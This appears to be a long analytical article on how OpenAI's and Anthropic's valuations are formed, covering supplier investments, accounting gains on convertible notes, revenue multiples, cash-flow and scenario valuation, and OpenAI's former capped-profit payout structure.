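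Anthropic's May round, at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion, offers a rough test of the April quotes. The brokers' quote of about $1 trillion was around 11% above that valuation, while February's price was less than half of it. The test was not fully independent, because the investors negotiating in May had presumably seen the brokers' quotes.

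## What happens to the price when the investor is also the supplier?

Most investors gain from an AI company's shares only if the shares rise in value. A chip or cloud supplier that buys shares in a customer also gains when the customer spends money with it. It can therefore afford to pay more for a share than other buyers would, and may accept a price above what the share alone is worth. Two suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia, promised $80 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's early 2026 round, and suppliers have backed Anthropic since 2023.

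### The main deals

Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but only $15 billion of it at the start. OpenAI announced that the other $35 billion would follow when certain conditions were met. Alongside the investment, OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, by $100 billion over eight years, according to Amazon. OpenAI will use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. (The industry measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws.)

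GeekWire found in Amazon's regulatory filings that Amazon can buy its remaining $35 billion of OpenAI shares whenever it likes, and that two events can force it to. One is a milestone that the companies have kept secret, after which Amazon has five business days to pay. The other is OpenAI's preparation for an IPO. OpenAI submitted its confidential draft filing in June 2026, so it may already have been able to demand the money. The commitment ends if the two companies end their collaboration agreement, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*.

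Amazon's conditional $35 billion made up 29% of the $122 billion round. Without it, OpenAI's post-money valuation would be $817 billion and Amazon would own 1.8% of the company instead of 5.9%, but the share price would be the same. Amazon's right to buy more shares at any time is also valuable. If the price is fixed at that of the March round, $35 billion would buy shares worth about $51 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in the autumn. Part of Amazon's first $15 billion arguably paid for that right.

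Nvidia's $30 billion investment came with a simpler arrangement. OpenAI announced that it would use five gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's systems, three for running its models and two for training them, and mentioned no conditions on the investment.

When OpenAI replaced its existing ownership claims with new ones in October 2025, Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune. That figure is based on a $500 billion valuation, and Microsoft had invested only about $13 billion over several years. In the same deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights as OpenAI's cloud provider.

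The chipmaker AMD did the reverse and offered its customer a stake in itself. In October 2025 it granted OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares later, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches targets, the last of which is $600. At that price all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. The warrant works much like a discount on the chips, paid in AMD shares, and it doesn't set a price for OpenAI.

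Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to Augment. It invested another $5 billion in the May funding round, bringing the total to $18 billion paid, with up to $15 billion still conditional. Google committed $40 billion in April and had put in about $23 billion by the listing, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. AMD agreed in July 2026 to invest up to $5 billion alongside a chip deal, according to The Information.

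When Anthropic listed, seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the IPO price of $83. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) lists them as Google and Nvidia, which bought $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that a contract limits Google's stake in Anthropic, so its agreement allowed it to buy fewer shares and provide the rest of the money through a note.

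| Investor and customer | Cash paid or promised outright | Conditional money | Linked purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion | $35 billion | $100 billion over 8 years, on top of $38 billion |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | $30 billion | none announced | 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | about $13 billion, in earlier years | none announced | $250 billion of Azure services |
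| Amazon in Anthropic | $18 billion | up to $15 billion | at least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | $33 billion, including $10 billion at the IPO | part of the $40 billion commitment | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | share of the $26 billion at the IPO | up to $5 billion from 2025 | $31.4 billion |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | $10 billion at the IPO | up to $10 billion from 2025 | up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia capacity |

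### What the shares cost the supplier

The supplier's real cost is what it pays for the shares, minus the profit on any sales that it would not have made without the investment:

net cost = investment − (extra sales × profit margin)

implied valuation = net cost ÷ stake

Nvidia's $30 billion buys 3.5% of OpenAI at an $852 billion valuation. If the investment brings Nvidia $30 billion of extra chip sales, and 60% of this is profit, Nvidia earns back $18 billion and its stake costs a net $12 billion. An investor with no chips to sell would have to buy in at a valuation of about $340 billion ($12 billion divided by 3.5%) to do as well.

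The result depends almost entirely on how many of the sales are extra:

| Extra chip sales | Profit at a 60% margin | Net cost of the stake | Implied valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | $30 billion | $852 billion |
| $10 billion | $6 billion | $24 billion | $682 billion |
| $20 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion | $511 billion |
| $30 billion | $18 billion | $12 billion | $341 billion |
| $50 billion | $30 billion | $0 | $0 |

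In the last row, Nvidia gets its stake for free. The table slightly overstates the discount because Nvidia pays now and earns the profit later. If the $18 billion profit arrived in equal parts over five years, and Nvidia could earn 10% a year elsewhere, that profit would be worth about $13.6 billion today. The implied valuation would then be about $465 billion.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI involves larger purchases. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026), a margin of 39%. If the investment caused all of OpenAI's additional $100 billion of spending, and that spending were equally profitable, Amazon would earn back $39 billion of its $50 billion, and the implied valuation would be around $190 billion. If the investment caused only a quarter of the spending, the implied valuation would be around $690 billion.

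The investor gets no discount if the sales would have happened anyway. Amazon said in July 2026 that it would spend $220 billion that year and still lack the capacity to meet demand (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). A supplier that can sell everything it makes has to turn down another customer's order for each one it fills for OpenAI, so its total sales hardly change. But the shortage may not last for the eight years of Amazon's contract, and a large signed order would be most valuable to Amazon if demand fell.

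A long waiting list for a supplier's chips suggests that few of its sales to a company depended on its investment in that company, since other customers would have bought the chips. If OpenAI pays more per chip than other customers of its size, then some of the money a supplier invests in its shares is a payment that OpenAI will return through the higher price. The contracts that would show what OpenAI pays are secret.

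A change in what the customer buys is easier to see. OpenAI already ran Nvidia's older systems in data centres belonging to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so Nvidia would probably have sold it many of the new ones without investing. OpenAI had made little use of Amazon's Trainium chip, so Amazon is more likely to have won business that would otherwise have gone to a competitor. Having OpenAI as a user may also persuade other companies to try the chip, which would help Amazon even while its data centres are full.

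It also matters whether investors with nothing to sell pay the same price. SoftBank did so when it bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares in February, but it already owned a large stake. Anthropic's round in May is better evidence. Four investment firms led it, and only $15 billion of the $65 billion came from cloud companies, which had promised that money earlier. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part, but most of the money probably came from investors who would gain only if the shares rose.

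### Is this ordinary vendor finance?

In vendor finance, a seller helps its customer pay. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers have often helped airlines finance new planes. The supplier is usually well placed to judge the risk, because it knows the product and can see how fast the customer's orders are growing. A fast-growing company with few assets also has reason to sell shares rather than borrow, since it owes shareholders no fixed payments.

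Anthropic's finances support this view. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had nearly that much in cash, so it can hardly have been relying on its suppliers' money. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent about $9 billion on computing (Mark 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows an $80.7 billion half-year loss*), so its customers were paying for its chips. Google and Amazon had invested $41 billion before the listing, but Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion with them. Most of that money has to come from its customers.

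The opposing argument is that when an aircraft maker lends to an airline, nobody uses the loan to value the airline, whereas the price Nvidia pays for 3.5% of OpenAI helps set the valuation of the whole company. If Nvidia overpays because it expects to earn the money back on chips, anyone who relies on that valuation will overestimate what OpenAI is worth to an investor who sells no chips.

At AWS's current margin, Anthropic's $110 billion commitment would earn Amazon about $43 billion in profit, more than twice the $18 billion it has invested. If most of those sales would not have happened without the investment, Amazon could lose its entire stake and still come out ahead. A supplier in that position has little reason to bargain hard over the share price.

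Mark compares Anthropic's arrangements to the dot-com boom, when the telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel financed their own customers. Many of those customers soon failed, and the equipment makers lost the money and the future orders. The comparison fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI is making large operating losses, so it has to pay its suppliers partly with money from investors, who include those same suppliers. A supplier can therefore report higher sales that it funded itself, and if investors stop contributing, OpenAI's valuation and the supplier's sales would both fall.

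Suppliers probably raised OpenAI's price in early 2026 by more than they raised Anthropic's in May. Most buyers in Anthropic's round had nothing to sell the company, while two suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia, set the terms of OpenAI's round with SoftBank.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending over about a decade. About 80% of this either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The largest of these commitments were $161.2 billion of equipment leases linked to the chip designer Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. A deal with xAI for up to $84.5 billion was easier to leave. The total had grown to about $900 billion by November.

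The minimum payments to Google and Amazon come to about $28 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in 2025. It can afford the commitments if revenue stays near the $81 billion annualised rate of October 2026, but they are hard to cut if revenue falls.

They also give suppliers a protection that other shareholders lack. If Anthropic failed, its creditors would have a claim on its assets ahead of its shareholders. Google and Amazon would be creditors for unpaid computing bills, and possibly for some of the spending Anthropic had promised, so they could recover money as suppliers even if their shares became worthless. A supplier therefore takes less risk than an ordinary fund that buys the same share at the same price.

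### How the price gets into the suppliers' profits

US accounting rules let a company keep an unlisted share at its purchase price until someone pays a different price for a similar share, and then change the value to match. This is simpler than the model-based Level 3 estimates that investment funds use, but it makes the investor's profits jump when an AI company raises money. Anthropic sold a 6.7% stake in May 2026, and Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the same quarter, according to AllMind.

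Amazon's convertible notes, loans it made to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, follow a different rule, under which gains don't count as profit until Amazon converts the notes into shares. At the end of March 2026 Amazon valued the notes at $42.2 billion, including $36.3 billion of gain not yet counted as profit, according to the filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). Amazon's $16.8 billion gain in the first quarter was more than half of its pre-tax profit, and Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the gain came from Anthropic's February funding round and from converting some of the notes. Because Amazon decides when to convert, within a limit on its ownership, it has some control over when these gains appear in its profit.

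Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported gains of about $28.7 billion on its private holdings in the first quarter, mostly from Anthropic. Those gains made up nearly half of its profit. Alphabet gained another $99.0 billion on its stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic in the second quarter, then lost $8.7 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Anthropic raised no new funding round in the third quarter, so much of the loss probably came from SpaceX, which had been publicly traded since June.

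These swings can hide how the main business is doing. In the third quarter Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% while its net profit fell 24%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Amazon's operating profit rose 61% in the same quarter, but its net profit fell slightly, mainly because the year-earlier figure included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

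Amazon owned about 1.94 billion Anthropic shares at the IPO, so each $1 change in the share price changes the value of its stake by about $1.94 billion. At $83 a share, Amazon's and Google's stakes were together worth about $308 billion. They had paid $51 billion, so their gain was nearly $260 billion, not counting the notes Amazon has yet to convert.

SoftBank is mainly a financial investor in OpenAI, but its accounts depend on the valuation in a similar way. For the six months to September 2025, it reported a gain of about $15 billion on OpenAI, based on the $500 billion valuation in an employee share sale where SoftBank was a buyer.

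SoftBank has also relied heavily on borrowing to pay for its OpenAI shares, which makes the valuation matter even more. Suppose an investor borrows $10 billion against $30 billion of OpenAI shares, priced at a company valuation of $852 billion, and promises that the loan will never exceed half the value of the shares. If OpenAI's valuation falls below $568 billion, the investor breaks that promise and must repay part of the loan or provide more security. OpenAI has no daily share price, so the lender relies largely on funding rounds and appraisals. An investor with this kind of loan gains a lot from keeping the next round's price up, and may buy shares in it partly for that reason.

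### Why Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in half a year

Amazon's gain on its notes is Anthropic's loss. The notes let Amazon exchange its loans for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the loan. Every $1,000 lent converts into 198 shares at $5.05 or 478 shares at $2.09. At the IPO price of $83, those shares are worth about $16,400 and $39,700 respectively.

Anthropic records the notes at their estimated market value. By the end of June 2026, it had borrowed only $6.2 billion through its outstanding notes but valued them at $108.6 billion, as Mark reports from the prospectus. The increase in their value over the half-year accounted for $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss. Its operating loss, which leaves out the notes, was $693 million. In 2025, about $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss also came from revaluing financing of this kind.

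Amazon's accounts provide a rough check on Anthropic's $108.6 billion figure. Between the February and May funding rounds, Anthropic's price rose by a factor of about 2.4, from $380 billion post-money to $900 billion pre-money. Multiplying Amazon's March value of $42.2 billion by 2.4 gives about $100 billion, which is close to Anthropic's figure and fits Mark's description of the notes as mostly Amazon's.

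Anthropic paid out no cash for this loss, but other shareholders bear a cost because Amazon can pay a few dollars each for shares that the public bought at $83. The fully diluted valuation already includes that cost, since it counts the shares that the notes can convert into. Subtracting $108.6 billion of debt from that valuation would count the notes twice.

Amazon could still convert its remaining notes into about 1.54 billion shares after the listing. If Anthropic continues to record the notes at market value, each $1 rise in its share price will reduce its reported profit by about $1.5 billion, and each $1 fall will increase it by the same amount.

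## How much of the price is a bet on one enormous outcome?

In May 2026 investors bought Anthropic shares at a valuation of $965 billion, when the company had $47 billion of annualised revenue, so most of the profits they were counting on can only come if the company grows much larger. Investors usually value such a company by comparing its price with its revenue or by forecasting its profits. Small changes in the inputs can move either estimate by hundreds of billions of dollars.

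### Multiples of revenue

The revenue figure is an estimate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, OpenAI and Anthropic both annualise revenue by multiplying four weeks of it by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies a month of subscription revenue by 12. When revenue is growing fast, the result is far from a year of actual sales. If a company took in $100 million over the past four weeks, its annualised revenue is $1.3 billion. If its revenue had been growing 15% every four weeks, its sales over the past year were about $640 million, and at the same pace next year's would be nearly $4 billion.

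Growth like this is hard to forecast, even for professionals. In June, Rolfes (2026) estimated in *Anthropic*, a PitchBook research note, that the company would book $35 billion to $44 billion of revenue in 2026. Anthropic booked $16.3 billion in the first half, and Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the full year should come to more than $50 billion.

Companies also differ in what they count as revenue. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an Anthropic model, Anthropic records the full $100 and treats the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through cloud providers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) notes that accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

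This difference at least partly explains why OpenAI's reported annualised revenue fell from nearly $70 billion to about $50 billion in the autumn of 2026. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own. OpenAI's March round valued the company at $852 billion, which is 12 times the higher figure and 17 times the lower one.

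Accounting may not explain the whole gap, because customers would have to be buying roughly $20 billion a year of OpenAI's models through partners without OpenAI recording the money. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) recounts another explanation, from *The Information*. One investor made the estimate after OpenAI's finance chief said that annualised revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Adding 70% to the $40 billion reported for mid-August gives $68 billion, but if revenue grew 70% to reach $50 billion, it started from about $29 billion. OpenAI has told investors that it expects to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, which would bring the multiple back to 12.

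Counting revenue the way OpenAI does would cut Anthropic's by about 6% to 10%, according to a person familiar with Anthropic's finances cited by Axios. That would raise May's multiple from 20.5 to about 22 or 23. Rolfes also removes revenue from Amazon and Google, which are both investors and business partners, and gets a multiple of 28 to 39, but he has to guess how much that revenue is.

The other soft input is the multiple, which investors often borrow from similar companies. In August several of Anthropic's backers expected it to list at $2 trillion, or 43 times the $47 billion revenue figure. Dina's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* (2026) points out that the software company Palantir and the cloud company Nebius had traded at about 55 times revenue, which would have valued Anthropic at $2.6 trillion. One investor called 30 times revenue the "incredibly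 low end". Three months later Anthropic listed at under 19 times its October revenue.

### Forecasts of profit

The more careful method is to forecast the cash a company will have left after its running costs, taxes and investment, known as free cash flow, and convert it into today's money. The conversion uses a discount rate, which is the yearly return that investors want for the risk. At 12%, $112 next year is worth $100 now. Once a company is growing steadily, the formula is short:

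value of the company = yearly free cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

Rolfes applied this method to Anthropic in reverse, working out what would justify a $965 billion valuation. With a 12% discount rate and 3% growth after 2030, Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. If it kept 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, at least seven times its mid-2026 level.

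Dividing $135 billion by 9% gives a value of $1.5 trillion in 2030, and discounting that for four years at 12% gives the upper figure of about $950 billion. The table keeps the $135 billion forecast and changes only the other two inputs.

| Discount rate | 2% growth after 2030 | 3% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.15 trillion | $1.32 trillion | $1.54 trillion |
| 12% | $0.86 trillion | $0.95 trillion | $1.07 trillion |
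| 15% | $0.59 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $0.70 trillion |

Two analysts who agree about Anthropic's business in 2030 could therefore disagree by a factor of 2.6 about its value today. They are also unlikely to agree about the business. Anthropic spent 71 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. Rolfes thinks the company would be worth at most $290 billion if computing kept taking more than 65 cents. His central case is $550 billion to $875 billion, and only his optimistic case, $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, exceeds what investors had just paid.

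OpenAI's own forecast leads to a similar result. The Daily Upside's *As Costs Mount, OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win* reports that OpenAI expected $280 billion of revenue in 2030, up from $13.1 billion in 2025, or growth of about 84% a year. With Rolfes's margins and rates, that revenue would make OpenAI worth about $590 billion to $690 billion today, well below its March price of $852 billion.

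This test is harsh, because a company growing that fast would not suddenly slow to 3%. Three more years of 25% growth would raise the top estimate to at least $960 billion. But then the price depends on what happens after 2030, which nobody can forecast with much confidence.

### Adding up the outcomes

A single forecast hides the fact that AI companies could end up in very different places. Investors can instead list several outcomes and weight each by its probability:

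value today = (probability 1 × value 1 + probability 2 × value 2 + …) ÷ (1 + yearly return)^years

Someone who pays $965 billion for a company and wants 15% a year for ten years needs it to be worth about $3.9 trillion on average by then, because money growing at 15% a year roughly quadruples in a decade. The outcomes and probabilities below are invented for illustration and average to that value.

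| Invented outcome after ten years | Probability | Value of the company | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy and this company keeps much of the profit | 10% | $30 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| The company becomes one of several technology giants | 30% | $3 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| The company falls behind | 60% | $0.1 trillion | $0.06 trillion |

The average is $3.96 trillion, which is worth $979 billion today. The top case supplies about three-quarters of that value, though it has only a one-in-ten chance of happening. If that case were impossible and the company fell behind instead, the value today would be about $240 billion.

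Moving five percentage points of probability from the top case to the bottom one cuts the value by 38%, to $609 billion. Nobody has a good way to tell whether the top case has a 5% or a 10% chance. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on days with a 10% forecast, but the top case will happen at most once. Two investors could therefore study the same accounts, make no mistakes and reach valuations $370 billion apart, and the price of a private round would reflect only the more optimistic estimate.

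A value of $30 trillion would be far more than any company has ever been worth. At 25 times yearly profit, it would require $1.2 trillion of profit a year, or about 1% of what the world economy now produces. Anthropic's plans point towards an outcome of this kind. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes "closing the loop", in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Some OpenAI investors bought a claim to only part of such an outcome, because the company's profit cap passed returns above a limit to its charity.

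Today's shareholders will almost certainly own less than the whole company in ten years, because AI companies keep selling new shares and giving shares to staff. The formula ignores these future shares, and even the fully diluted count leaves them out. If today's owners end up with 70%, the same outcomes are worth $685 billion to them, and the average outcome needed to justify $965 billion rises to $5.6 trillion.

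OpenAI will probably dilute its owners more than most companies do. Deutscher (2026) notes in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that it had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments by July. New money can make the good outcomes likelier or larger, but an investor who counts those benefits in the scenarios also has to count the smaller stake.

### Why uncertainty can raise the price

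Uncertainty usually makes an investment less attractive, but it can make an option-like claim more attractive because the owner's losses are limited. Such a claim pays little in most outcomes and a great deal in a few.

Suppose a start-up will need another $10 billion in two years to finish a product, and by then its owners will know what the finished product would be worth. If it is equally likely to be worth $8 billion or $12 billion, they will pay only in the good case and gain $2 billion. Ignoring interest, the right to make that choice is worth $1 billion today. If the product is equally likely to be worth nothing or $20 billion, its average value is still $10 billion, but the gain in the good case is $10 billion and the right is worth $5 billion. The wider spread makes the right more valuable because the owners can decline to pay in the bad case.

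This effect is weaker for a company that has to commit its money before it knows the outcome. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts, so it is less free to stop than the start-up. Its shareholders can still walk away, since they cannot lose more than they paid, but its suppliers would then bear some of the loss.

Uncertainty about growth also raises value. A company that grows 25% a year for ten years becomes 9.3 times larger. If it instead has equal chances of growing at 10% and at 40%, its average growth rate is the same, but it becomes nearly 16 times larger on average, because compounding adds far more in the fast case than it takes away in the slow one. Pástor and Veronesi (2006) used this argument in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* to show that uncertainty about future profits could plausibly account for the very high prices of internet-era technology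 shares. The collapse of those prices is consistent with both their argument and a bubble.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is an extreme case. In July 2026 it had a $32 billion valuation and no product or revenue, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Nvidia invested in it that month, but neither company disclosed the amount. By late August the start-up had raised $7 billion in total and seemed close to unveiling a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

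Rolfes lists the company's revenue multiple as infinity, so only the scenario formula works. At a 15% annual return, a $32 billion valuation today requires an average value of about $130 billion in ten years. A 13% chance of a $1 trillion company would give that average, and so would a 1.3% chance of a $10 trillion company. The price alone cannot show which of these the investors had in mind.

Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a model built for other firms to adapt, which the company admits is not the best available. In September the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $40 billion or more before the investment, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking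 Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) puts the planned amount at $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, which sells chips.

Investors are also paying for research ideas at a smaller scale. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at four times its January valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). If its research works, it could greatly reduce the cost of competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, so its success would hurt some of the same investors' larger bets.

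### AI and share prices in economic research

The scenario formula values every dollar of future profit equally, whatever else is happening in the world, but economists who study asset prices usually don't. An investment that pays out when its owners are poor is worth more than one that pays the same amount when they are rich, for the same reason people buy fire insurance.

Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, applies this idea to AI shares in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). The paper models a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy richer but the typical household poorer. In the main example, total consumption rises by 50% while the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. A dollar then matters to it about three times as much. At the same time, AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by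 only a fifth. Households therefore pay extra for AI shares as partial insurance against losing their income.

Even a small chance of a singularity has a large effect in the model. The table gives the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

These figures leave out the possibility that a singularity kills everyone. If one in five singularities did, AI shares in the last row would trade at 20.5 times dividends instead of 26.5, because no shareholders would be alive to receive dividends after such an event.

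If Chen is right, investors may accept a lower average return on AI shares than on other risky assets, and a high price may partly reflect fear of AI rather than confidence in its profits. An investor who accepts a 10% annual return would need Anthropic to be worth an average of $2.5 trillion after ten years, not $3.9 trillion.

The model does not show that real investors think this way. Chen assumed the probabilities, and the results are sensitive to them and to the method of calculation. The paper also has a simpler formula, which ignores that AI companies have less room to grow after the first singularity. With the inputs of the last row, it would put AI shares at about 76 times dividends. AI agents wrote the body of the paper as an experiment in automated research. Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, about when households would try to block AI development, is incorrect as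 written, but the results on prices don't depend on it.

The insurance in the model also comes only from listed shares, since households cannot buy private ones. If they could, they could protect themselves fully and most of the premium would disappear. The stock market debuts of SpaceX and Anthropic should therefore slightly reduce the premium on all AI shares. A fund that buys private shares for profit needs the insurance less, so the argument probably explains less of OpenAI's price than of a listed company's.

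Chen's premium also depends on workers losing out. In the model from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks that only people can do, but they collapse once machines can do everything. If wages and AI profits rose together, AI shares would be poor insurance, because they would pay out when people were already doing well.

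Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, describe what could happen in that case. While a new technology is small, its risks affect few people and uncertainty pushes its share prices up. As the whole economy comes to rely on it, a disappointment would hurt almost everyone, so investors demand a higher return and prices fall, even if the technology succeeds. Their theory and Chen's therefore imply opposite effects on share prices, and which one applies to AI depends largely on whether ordinary households gain or lose from it.

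An investor who raises the probability of the $30 trillion case should arguably raise the discount rate too. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2024) argues that people who expect to become much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save, which should drive interest rates up. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today. In the invented example, discounting at 18% instead of 15% would cut the value from $979 billion to about $760 billion.

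### Who would keep the gains

The sceptics' main objection is that AI could transform the economy while the companies that build it earn ordinary profits, because competition forces them to charge little more than their costs. Farmers, airlines and makers of solar panels have all created enormous value that went mostly to their customers.

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that US innovators captured only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations from 1948 to 2001, with the rest going mostly to consumers. If AI eventually produced benefits of $10 trillion a year and its developers kept 2.2%, the whole industry would earn $220 billion a year and, at 25 times profit, be worth $5.5 trillion. At the same multiple, a single company worth $30 trillion would have to keep 12% of those benefits.

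An average over half a century of innovations may be a poor guide to AI, since a few companies have kept far more than 2% of the value they created. But there is some evidence that AI customers switch easily. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, then grew by 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to rivals' models catching up. The price of a given level of AI ability has also been falling quickly, as it would under competition, though cheaper computing would have the same effect.

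The best reply is that customers build their work around a particular model. Rolfes estimates that a lead on performance tests halves in six to twelve months, but the cost of switching lasts longer once a model is part of a company's software and compliance procedures. He credits Anthropic's coding tool with 54% of the business market. Investors who expect AI to improve itself argue, more radically, that the leader could pull so far ahead that rivals never catch up. The top case in the table more or less requires one of these arguments to hold on a huge scale.

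Buying shares in every frontier company is still a bet on an enormous outcome. At their latest prices, Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion and OpenAI $1.25 trillion, and Rolfes puts xAI at $250 billion, based on its merger with SpaceX. For the three together to return 15% a year for ten years, their combined value would have to average about $12 trillion across possible outcomes, before any dilution. An investor who owns all three doesn't have to pick the winner, but still needs the winners to keep a large share of the gains.

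## How did a cap on investors' profits change what a stake was worth?

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI limited how much its investors could collect, however successful the company became, under an arrangement known as a capped profit. Profits above the cap belonged to the charity that had founded the company. The value of both the investors' stakes and the charity's claim therefore depended on how large a success seemed possible.

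### The 2019 structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in control. Investors and employees had to accept in writing that the mission came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about paying investors.

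The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later caps to be lower, since it would have made more progress by then. The University of Michigan invested $20 million early on, and a court exhibit that The Next Web reported in May 2026 lists a $2 billion target for its stake. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) treats that target as the stake's value. Under the cap, though, $2 billion was the most Michigan could receive, and a capped stake is worth its maximum only if full payment is certain and imminent.

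Later caps were lower. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Microsoft's became public in May 2026, during a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board set a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or about seven times the money. GeekWire found that a footnote in the memo raised the target by 20% a year from 2025. Musk lost because he had sued too late, Fortune reports, so the court never ruled on whether the charity had received a fair share.

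### Who was paid first

The caps limited the total that OpenAI would ever pay each investor out of its profits, but not the price of a stake. The order of payments also mattered, because early investors would be paid before Microsoft, and the charity would be paid last. The table follows a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine summarised in *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024).

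| Slice of OpenAI's total profits | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $194 million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Next $17.3 billion | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Next slice, up to the cap | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Everything above the cap | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Levine did not know where the third slice ended, so he assumed Microsoft could get back ten times its $13.75 billion, or $137.5 billion. It would receive $13 billion from the second slice and need $124.5 billion more. At 49 cents on the dollar, that would take another $254 billion of profit. Adding the first $17.5 billion of profit gives a total cap of about $272 billion.

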